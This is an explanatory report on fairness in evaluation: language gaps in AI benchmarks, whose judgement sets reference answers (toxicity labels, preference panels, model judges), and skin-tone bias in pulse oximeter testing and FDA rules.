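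Across 20 models, the gap has nearly closed on two kinds of test. On school mathematics in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, the median value of *m* rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones. On multiple-choice reasoning in 28 languages, it rose from 0.75 to 0.93. Some of this improvement may come from memorization, since newer models could have been trained on the questions. Uppadhyay and colleagues found signs of this in 45.5% of the model-language combinations they checked on an earlier version of the mathematics test.

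Models still do worse in some languages on harder tasks. *XLGoBench* (2026), which tested models on algorithmic puzzles in seven languages, found almost perfect scores in every language on simple puzzles. Scores differed only at medium difficulty, and the gaps were largest for Tamil and Telugu. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, in English and ten other languages. With three attempts at each task, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.8 points lower outside English, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.1 points lower. Claude's gap was 14.0 points with a single attempt and 17.5 when a task counted only if all three attempts succeeded. Claude could often complete a task in another language, but far less reliably than in English, which matters to people who need an agent to succeed the first time, such as when booking a clinic appointment.

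For the smallest languages, *M-GATE* gives some of the most recent results. These are its translation scores on difficult texts, on a scale where 1 is best:

| Model | Maltese | Guarani | Kinyarwanda | Quechua | Fijian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 (high setting) | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
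| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both improved sharply in Guarani, Quechua and Fijian, though they still score well below their results in Maltese, an official language of the European Union. In Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, OpenAI's models made no progress and Anthropic's made little. Thousands of other languages have no benchmark, so nobody can say whether the gap is closing for them.

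How much worse a model does in low-resource languages depends on the model. On *DeepSEA* (2026), which covers Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 in mathematics in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages, but open-weight models did far worse in the low-resource languages. *MGAL* (2026), a long-document test, found that large open models matched closed ones in well-resourced languages but fell behind in the others, with a wider gap for small open models.

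In the World Bank's advice, Mahler and colleagues recommend "Small AI", meaning light applications that can run on an ordinary phone with a poor connection, because mobile data is expensive in low-income countries. But the models that fit on a phone are likely to be the ones that handle local languages worst. Mahler and colleagues also recommend training on local data, which can help, though each application would then need a test in the local language.

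### Knowledge, fluency and cost

A single score per language can hide why a model does badly in it. The third test in Bajpai and colleagues' study isolates knowledge by using facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and questioning models about them in eleven others, with no web search. Newer models were not clearly better at carrying facts from one language to another. The average value of *m* was 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between languages that do not, so a fact from a French article is more likely to reach a Spanish speaker than a Hindi speaker. Bajpai and colleagues consider this less important in practice now that models can search the web, although search cannot supply local knowledge that nobody has put online.

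Multiple-choice tests can hardly measure fluency, because the model only has to give a letter. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) has models translate texts through a series of languages and back again. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 through well-resourced languages and 79.4 through low-resource ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the averages were 79.0 and 27.8. Such failures can be dangerous. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports the foundation's warning about a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her water has broken. A model might translate this as saying that she has "thrown away water", and a nurse who read that would not realise that labour had begun.

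A model can cost more to use in one language than in another, even when its answers are equally good. Companies that sell access to models through programming interfaces usually charge by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or only a few letters. In *Double Jeopardy and Climate Impact in the Use of Large Language Models* (2024), Solatorio, Vicente and colleagues found that speakers of poorer countries' languages faced higher costs when they used OpenAI's GPT models this way. If a sentence takes 12 tokens in English and 36 in another language, sending it in that language costs three times as much.

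Many models now also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens. Bajpai and colleagues found that Gemini models' reasoning was about 5% longer for mathematics questions in other languages and 15–20% longer in most other settings. They argue that a fair comparison between languages should hold computing cost equal. If a clinic in Kigali paid more than one in London for the same correct answer, accuracy scores alone would not show the difference.

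### IndQA

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,278 untranslated questions about Indian culture and daily life, on subjects from food and sport to law and religion. The questions are in English, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) and ten of India's 22 official languages. OpenAI chose India partly because it is ChatGPT's second-largest market, an incentive that companies don't have for languages with few speakers, such as Fijian.

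The company worked with 261 Indian experts, all native-level speakers of the language they wrote in. They include journalists, professors, a chess grandmaster and a prize-winning Malayalam poet. The experts wrote the questions and an ideal answer to each, and reviewed one another's work. This brings in knowledge that no translation of an American exam could, though such distinguished people may not ask what a farmer or a domestic worker would ask. (Samiksha, another Indian benchmark, drew on the communities concerned.)

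For each question, the experts also listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each criterion. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets the first and last, it scores 70%. This method allows long answers in the user's own language, but it relies on the grading model understanding that language. Uppadhyay and colleagues note that such graders often agree poorly with people, particularly in low-resource languages.

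OpenAI then put each candidate question to GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed, so that the benchmark would leave room for improvement. As a result, scores on the benchmark are not a reliable way to compare different companies' models. Suppose two companies' models can each answer half of 1,000 questions, and their failures are unrelated. If the first company keeps only the 500 questions its own model failed, that model will score zero on the finished test and its rival will score about 50%. IndQA's selection was less extreme because it used several models, and later models will not fail on exactly the same questions. But they may share some of the earlier models' weaknesses, and OpenAI warns that the method could disadvantage all its models relative to other companies' models.

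OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to track its own progress, but the way it selected the questions may overstate that progress. It removed the questions that most of its models could answer. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some questions stayed in because GPT-4o happened to get them wrong when tested. A later model that was no better overall would score somewhat higher on those questions. The selection also makes low scores easy to misread, because a model that scores 35% on IndQA may answer most ordinary questions about India well. Scores in different languages are not comparable either, as OpenAI points out, because the questions differ.

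### The 2026 language commitment

On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation and the World Bank, signed a joint commitment organised by the Gates Foundation. The text, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a goal that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages should be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice". The signatories say they will work on open language data, benchmarks that track progress, tools that any developer can use, and protections for privacy and consent.

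The document gives no signatory a target, a sum of money or a list of languages, and it has no penalties. It calls for benchmarks and says that somebody must "ensure model-makers use them", but does not say who. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) says that participants will contribute according to their expertise and capabilities, and will work out the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, so the main pressure on signatories to keep their promises will be the risk of embarrassment.

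The goal also doesn't specify how well a tool must work for people to count as able to use it. A chatbot that translates greetings into Quechua and one that can safely advise a Quechua-speaking mother about a fever might both qualify. The coalition's members include the companies whose products it will judge, and whoever chooses the benchmark and the pass mark will largely decide whether the coalition succeeds.

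Some organizations have shown signs of good faith. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI, told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". Google is paying for more than 150,000 hours of speech recordings from every district of India to capture dialects as well as languages. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), another signatory, says its scale matters only if its members follow through, and it has asked its technology company members to test their systems on low-resource languages.

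Companies could start by reporting results on tests that already exist. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual benchmark. Developers almost never used tests people had written in African and Indian languages, and only four releases reported safety results in any language besides English.

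## Whose judgement sets the right answer

A sum has the same right answer in every language, but whether a comment is abusive, or which of two replies is more helpful, is a matter of judgement, so benchmark makers have to ask people. Often several raters label each item, and the most common label becomes the reference answer. For longer answers, experts may write a list of criteria, called a rubric, as they did for IndQA. Communities can write rubrics too. In pairwise preference tests such as Chatbot Arena, people vote between two answers, and models are ranked by their wins and losses rather than against a reference answer. With any of these methods, the result can depend on who takes part.

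### Eight raters against two

If eight raters from one group find a comment harmless and two from another group find it abusive, the majority label is "harmless". If the benchmark keeps only that label, a system that calls the comment abusive loses a point, even though both raters from the second group also found it abusive.

Hiring more raters in the same proportions doesn't help the minority view, because 80 votes against 20 give the same label as eight against two. With random selection, adding raters makes the minority view even less likely to win. If a benchmark's makers draw three raters at random from a large population that splits 80 to 20, the minority view wins about 10% of the time. With five raters it wins about 6% of the time, and with eleven, about 1%. Hiring equal numbers from both groups would produce a tie, so the label depends on whom the makers recruit.

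Such splits are common. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) examines five datasets of subjective ratings. In the largest, 17,172 people rated 107,620 comments for toxicity. Agreement between raters was 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each comment had fewer than five raters on average. Even with five raters chosen at random per comment, a group that makes up a tenth of all raters would have no rater on 59% of the comments.

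### Toxicity labels and the Perspective API

Two studies made toxicity labelling the classic case of this problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or abuse. The classifiers flagged tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on such data were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. They also told some raters each tweet's likely dialect, and those raters were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. Some of the original labels therefore probably came from raters who had misread the dialect.

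The most influential source of toxicity labels has been the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter training text in 29. Perspective supplied the scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of whether models produce toxic text, and for the toxicity part of the HELM suite. In much of this research, "toxic" meant that Perspective had scored a text above a cut-off such as 0.7.

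The scores ultimately came from people, but Jigsaw did not document who they were. It publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let raters apply the label if either condition held. Later studies found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English, LGBTQ content and slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure these disparities but cannot tell whether they come from the raters, their instructions or the texts they saw.

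Using the same tool to filter training data and to evaluate the finished model can also hide the tool's errors. Suppose a developer uses Perspective to remove toxic text from its training data, and the filter wrongly removes a lot of African American English. The finished model will be worse at understanding people who write that way. It will also seldom produce the dialect, so Perspective will give its output a low toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues found each of these steps in published work, but did not measure how much harm they do together.

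The right answers also changed without notice, because Jigsaw retrained the model and did not let users choose a fixed version. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The order of the 37 language models in HELM's toxicity ranking also changed, although their answers were the same.

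The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no help with moving to another. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun tests that depend on the service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed record, but they found no adequate replacement. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

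Perspective was not necessarily worse than its rivals. Jigsaw itself reported that an early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and it published more about its model than most companies do, which gave critics more to find. Perspective detected hate speech better than academic models did in realistic conditions, though it still did poorly.

### HUMAINE

Preference tests don't use existing labels, but their rankings still depend on who votes, and Chatbot Arena's volunteers are anonymous. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduces HUMAINE, a test that records who the voters are. It had 23,404 participants and covered 28 models. The researchers recruited from 22 groups in the United States and the United Kingdom: six by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by political affiliation. One person could belong to several groups.

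Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once. The participant then said which model was better, or declared a tie, overall and on four qualities: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety.

Petrova and colleagues turned these votes into a ranking with an extended Bradley–Terry model. In the basic version, every AI model has a hidden skill, and the chance that one beats another depends on the difference between their skills. The extended version allows ties and adjusts for the groups to which the voter belongs. The advantage of model A over model B for a particular voter is

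η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

where θ is a model's skill across all voters and u is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age, ethnic and political groups. The chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the proportions e^η : ν : e^(−η), where ν reflects how readily people declare ties on that question.

Suppose A and B are equally skilled overall, but a young voter's groups favour A enough to make η equal to 0.3, and ν is 0.2. The proportions are then 1.35 : 0.2 : 0.74, so this voter picks A 59% of the time, declares a tie 9% of the time and picks B 32% of the time. An older voter whose groups favour B by the same amount would pick B 59% of the time and A 32%. A ranking that ignored age would place the models level, even though each voter prefers one of them.

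To produce the overall ranking, the researchers weighted each group's adjustments by its share of the population in census data. They then calculated how many points each model would earn if it played each of the other 27 once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. All of these models are now old, so the disagreement between groups will stay relevant longer than the winner.

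Age divided people most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. A company that chose a chatbot for pensioners based on young people's votes could easily choose the wrong one.

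Some of this movement is chance. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, only about 130 to 190 per model, and many lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably. A small random change in the votes could move one of these models several places. But chance should affect the age, political and ethnic rankings roughly similarly, so it is unlikely to explain why the shifts were about twice as large for age.

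Ethnicity may matter more than the average for ethnic groups suggests. Participants picked their own topics, and most asked for information, so their conversations may rarely have touched on anything ethnic groups disagree about. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues conclude that open conversation is a poor way to test safety and that people need specific scenarios to judge it.

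All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants, and their finding that a benchmark needs carefully recruited participants is good for its business. They have released the data, so others can check the analysis. The participants were Prolific's own users, who received £9 an hour. Census weights can correct for having too few older people, but older people who do paid studies online are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age, and weighting can't correct for that. HUMAINE also covers only two rich, mostly English-speaking countries and does not stratify participants by gender, education or income.

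### PRISM and newer multi-country data

An earlier project covered more countries with far fewer people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. The researchers encouraged participants to discuss their values and topics that divide their communities. The models' rankings differed by region. LLaMA-7B, a small model, fell seven places among participants in Asia, while Mistral-7B rose seven places among those in Africa. The samples were small, so the exact shifts are uncertain.

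Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses for everybody. They repeatedly drew 100 people from their US sample, took the model those people rated highest, and checked how well it suited others. Compared with representative panels, all-White panels tended to choose models that suited the US sample better on average but suited non-White people worse. The average rose because White participants gained more than the others lost. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panel.

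In PRISM, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting a participant's top rating when it appeared with three others. The sample was also uneven. All participants spoke English, over 65% were White, and more than 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

Widening the panel may not be enough if all the answers its members can choose from are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone struggling with a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in English. Almost all the models leaned towards secular values and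 self-expression, a range that included only 41% of participants' preferences.

This limits what a preference test can measure. If all the answers are secular, a religious rater's vote shows only which secular answer that person minds least. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

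*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) covered more countries by building its dataset without raters. It started from an existing survey of people's values in 92 countries and used language models to turn the answers into invented chatbot requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The first release has about 500,000 of these, based on 100 survey respondents in each of 20 countries. The conversion lost some information. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time using the survey answers, and 78.0% of the time using the invented preferences. People in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on the data gave answers more typical of their country's values. But a language model predicted what each respondent would have preferred, so the method depends on how accurate those predictions are for people from each country.

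### Language models as judges

Many benchmarks now use a language model to grade answers, because it is much cheaper than a panel of people. The results are also easier to repeat, as long as the developer keeps the same version available. But one model's biases then affect every grade. Asking the model ten times doesn't help much, because it mostly repeats the same mistakes, whereas ten people may make different mistakes that partly cancel out.

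*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with human raters on how offensive, polite or intimate various texts were. It scored how closely each model's distribution of ratings matched that of each demographic group of raters, with 1 being a perfect match. When the models weren't told whom to represent, their ratings came closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Among models tuned to follow instructions, the average gap between the match scores for White and Black raters was 0.047. This gap is modest, like moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale, but it could affect every item in a benchmark.

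Telling the instruction-tuned models to answer as a member of a group they represented badly made the problem worse. On offensiveness, telling them to answer as a Black rater reduced their match with actual Black raters by 0.074. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet the instruction to answer as a woman still raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models were following stereotypes.

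The problem was much weaker for intimacy and did not appear for politeness. Models without instruction tuning improved for every group. The study used only English texts and models of up to 70 billion parameters. The largest commercial models might do better, although bigger models in the study were no better at taking on a group's view.

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tilt in 11 models from 2024 or earlier. Nine models' judgements were closest to those of American raters aged 18 to 29. Eight models were closest to raters earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, though three were closest to the lowest earners. The study had only 100 raters, so its results for individual groups are rough.

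Defenders of model judges can reply that people also disagree with each other. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical answers, GPT-4.1 grades responses against criteria written by doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the model agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time. That is a good reason to use it for routine grading, but a judge can match that overall rate while agreeing more often with some doctors than with others.

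### When disagreement is error

Researchers disagree about how to handle split votes among raters. The traditional approach treats them as noise, because raters get tired, misread instructions or lack knowledge, and a majority vote removes many of their mistakes. Xu and colleagues object that majority voting also removes the views of minorities. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to record systematic disagreement, broken down by who the raters are and whom a comment targets.

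Sometimes the choice to keep or discard a minority answer is easy. If nine raters say that the capital of France is Paris and one says Lyon, there is no reason to keep Lyon. HUMAINE removed fewer than 1.6% of its participants, after repeated warnings about careless messages, and this did not exclude any group. But if nine raters approve of abortion and one does not, the count cannot show that the one is mistaken.

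Medicine is harder, because doctors disagree about both facts and priorities. In HealthBench, two or more doctors judged whether an answer met a criterion, and they split in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the patient's question was ambiguous or left out important facts, but barely changed when medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Better-written test cases would therefore remove some disagreement without overruling anyone, but not much, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

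The identity of the doctor explained 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, so few doctors were consistently strict or lenient. Which doctors a benchmark hires could still matter. If doctors from rural clinics were stricter about advice to travel to a hospital and more lenient about home treatment, their overall strictness would look average. The difference would be part of the 81.8% of variation that neither the doctor nor the criterion explained.

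Groups of raters sometimes disagree because one group lacks information, rather than because their values differ. One way to check is to supply the information and see whether they still disagree. When raters in the study by Sap and colleagues learned which dialect they were reading, they called fewer tweets offensive, which points to errors in the original labels. Those errors followed group lines, because people unfamiliar with a dialect tend to misread it in the same way. If most raters are unfamiliar with the dialect, a majority vote confirms the mistake and discards the votes of those who understood the tweet.

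If informed raters still disagree, the case for keeping their votes is strong, but sorting those votes by demographic group has its own risks. Xu and colleagues found that age strongly predicted toxicity ratings, but that demographics did little to predict how people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier research that found a rater's past ratings or stated values predict new ratings better than demographics do. Two Black raters on a panel of ten do not speak for all Black people, and a benchmark that reports "the Black view" from their votes invites the same stereotyping as the model judges do.

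Differences of values don't all deserve equal weight. A rater who disapproves of homosexuality might sincerely call "I am a gay man" offensive. Kirk and colleagues ask whether some feedback is illegitimate, and whether a person's background affects their standing to say what counts as harm. An online forum might reasonably give more weight to the judgement of the people a comment insults than to that of bystanders. How to weigh these judgements is a moral decision, and the forum can't avoid it because it must either delete the comment or leave it up. If the benchmark includes the individual votes, each forum can at least make that decision for itself.

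Keeping only an average can hide differences in how groups judge the same comment. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. The two groups had the same average, but the men all chose ratings near the middle of the scale, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive.

Recording disagreement properly takes more raters than most benchmarks use. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) and *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) study how to divide a fixed budget between test items and raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that each rater has habits that carry over from one item to the next. Allowing for those habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on a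 dataset of chatbot safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. At 20 raters per comment, a budget for five ratings on each of 10,000 comments would cover only 2,500 comments.

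## Who the test subjects are: pulse oximeters, speech recognition and chatbots

Some products need test subjects as well as raters. The maker of a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, clips it to volunteers' fingers. A speech recognition company runs its software on recordings of people talking, and a chatbot developer has the chatbot answer people's messages. If these people are too much alike, a product can pass its test and still work badly for everyone else. The effect is easiest to see in pulse oximeters, which long predate today's AI.

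### How a pulse oximeter works

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much of the haemoglobin in a person's arteries is carrying oxygen. Haemoglobin is the protein that transports oxygen in red blood cells. Healthy people usually have a level of about 95% or more. Measuring it exactly requires taking blood from an artery, so hospitals and home users mostly rely on oximeters.

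The clip emits red light at a wavelength of 660 nanometres and infrared light at 940. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared, and haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red. Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse comes from the arteries. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part by the steady part, and then it compares the two results:

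R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) / (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

The device converts R into a percentage using a calibration curve. Manufacturers make this curve by measuring R in volunteers whose blood samples show their true oxygen level, so the volunteers affect the device's readings before others test it.

In practice, dividing by the steady part doesn't completely cancel out the effect of skin, though it should cancel out anything that absorbs a constant amount of light. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs a lot of light, and *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason to suspect biased readings. One proposed explanation is that each lamp emits a band of wavelengths and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones, so the light that reaches the blood is not quite the colour that the calibration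 curve assumes.

### Two volunteers in ten

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews oximeters before manufacturers can sell them for medical use. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommends testing a device on at least ten healthy people of varying age and sex. They breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers collect at least 200 pairs of measurements, each comparing the device's reading with a blood sample. At least two volunteers or 15% of the group, whichever is larger, should be "darkly pigmented", but the guidance gives no scale for judging this.

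The pass mark applies to everyone's readings together. It uses a measure called accuracy root mean square, or A_rms:

A_rms = √(average of (reading − true level)²)

A finger-clip oximeter's error, measured as A_rms, should be no more than 3 percentage points. The FDA explains that with an A_rms of 2 to 3, about 66% of readings fall within 2 to 3 points of the true oxygen level and about 95% within 4 to 6.

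Suppose a manufacturer tests ten people and takes 20 readings from each. For the eight with lighter skin the A_rms is 2 points, and for the two with darker skin it is 5. The combined figure is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 5²), or about 2.9, and the device passes. The device would have failed by a wide margin if the manufacturer had tested only people like the two with darker skin.

Besides differing from patients in skin colour, the volunteers are healthy, whereas many people who need an oximeter are very ill and have poor circulation in their fingers. The guidance allows sensors for newborn babies to be tested for accuracy on adults, because nobody is sure how to establish accuracy in newborns. If a sensor is new or much changed, the guidance also calls for some blood samples from babies to check that it fits and works.

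The 2017 edition of the international standard for oximeters asked for even less, requiring only ten people and setting no conditions on skin tone.

### Missed low oxygen in hospital patients

In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues used existing records from US hospitals to compare pulse oximeter readings with blood samples. They looked for cases in which the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96% but a blood sample taken within ten minutes showed less than 88%. Doctors call low oxygen that the device misses occult hypoxaemia.

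At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of such readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In a second set of records, from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of patients' circulation hardly changed them.

*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, objects that Sjoding and colleagues pooled oximeters from several makers. The objection is fair, because a pooled result cannot identify which devices are at fault or rule out that some work equally well for everybody. The records also gave patients' race instead of their skin tone, which varies widely among people of the same race.

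A later British study dealt with both problems. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had lent to covid patients to use at home. They measured the skin colour of 903 intensive-care patients with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records reflected light, and collected 11,018 pairs of oximeter readings and blood test results.

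All five models gave higher readings on darker skin. At the same true oxygen level, the reading for a typical patient with dark skin was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher than for a typical patient with light skin. The difference matters because home users had been told to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Among patients whose true level was 92% or below, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the model. Within each model, the rate for dark skin was at least 2.3 times the rate for light skin, and in one it was 7.1 times.

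Such a small shift can matter a lot. Suppose two patients both have a true level of 92%, and each patient's readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the first patient's readings average 92%, about 16% of them will be above 94%. If the second patient's average 93.5%, about 40% will be. Yet the A_rms is 2.0 for the first patient and 2.5 for the second, so the device is within the 3-point limit even if a regulator calculates it for each patient separately. In Martin and colleagues' data, too, A_rms depended mainly on random scatter and showed no consistent relationship with skin tone. Recruiting more people with dark skin would not have exposed the problem as long as A_rms remained the only measure.

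Martin and colleagues also found that the effect of dark skin on oximeter accuracy depended on the patient's oxygen level. When oxygen was high, all five models read too low, so the upward shift on dark skin brought readings closer to the truth. When oxygen was low, they read too high, and the shift made the error worse. Patients with light skin had more false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary hospital trips or oxygen treatment, though missing a dangerous fall in oxygen is usually more serious.

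These were inexpensive home devices tested on critically ill people, whose poor circulation may have enlarged the effect. The figures therefore don't apply directly to hospital monitors or to people at home with a mild infection. Of two previous studies with about 400 patients each, one found larger errors on darker skin and the other found no effect, though skin tone was judged in both by eye or other subjective means. In a laboratory study of 11 fingertip devices on healthy volunteers, nine performed worse for the people with the darkest skin.

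How much harm the missed cases have done is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review, concludes that Black patients probably experience occult hypoxaemia more often than White patients, and that patients who have it do worse than those who don't. It found too few comparable studies to establish whether the difference in missed cases leads to a difference in health. The errors can also affect tests for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens at night. Sleep clinics often use oximeters to judge its severity, so a patient whose breathing events go uncounted may get a milder diagnosis. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study in which scoring by oxygen level detected roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow measurements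 among Black participants than among White ones.

### The FDA's 2025 draft

In January 2025 the agency proposed a much more demanding test in the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025).

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Pairs of measurements | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Skin tone | At least 2 people or 15% "darkly pigmented" | At least 25% in each of three groups |
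| Error across all volunteers (A_rms, finger clip) | 3% or less | Less than 3% |
| Difference in average error between groups | No limit | Less than 1.5 points at oxygen levels above 85%, less than 3.5 points at 70–85% |

Researchers would assign volunteers to the three groups by comparing their foreheads with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades. They would also measure skin colour with an instrument to calculate the individual typology angle, which combines lightness and yellowness and is lower for darker skin. At least half of the darkest group would need an angle of −50° or less, so a manufacturer could not fill that group with people who barely qualify for it. In a study of 150 people, the darkest group would have at least 38 members, compared with two in the smallest study that the 2013 guidance allows.

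The limits on differences between groups matter even more than the numbers, because A_rms does not capture those differences. The manufacturer would have to show with statistical confidence that the true difference was below the limit, so a measured gap of 1.4 points would probably not be enough. Even so, Martin and colleagues consider the 1.5-point limit too generous, because it is about as large as the largest gap they found, and the gaps they found went with large differences in missed cases. They suggest that regulators may need stricter criteria because patients and doctors act on fixed cut-offs such as 94%.

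The draft still leaves some people out. It recommends excluding volunteers with uneven skin tone on the forehead or where the sensor sits, which simplifies measurement but means nobody tests the device on them. The volunteers would still be healthy adults, although the agency also wants some blood samples from children for devices meant for children under 12.

### Manufacturers' objections

More than 50 organisations and individuals commented on the draft. *Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the manufacturer Medtronic and two US trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, wanted the agency to follow the international standard. A committee was then revising that standard, which would require 24 volunteers, according to the Medical Device Manufacturers Association. Both associations called 150 volunteers an arbitrary number. They also said that the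 laboratories that run these studies could not handle that many, and that the resulting shortages might affect newborns and other small groups of patients most.

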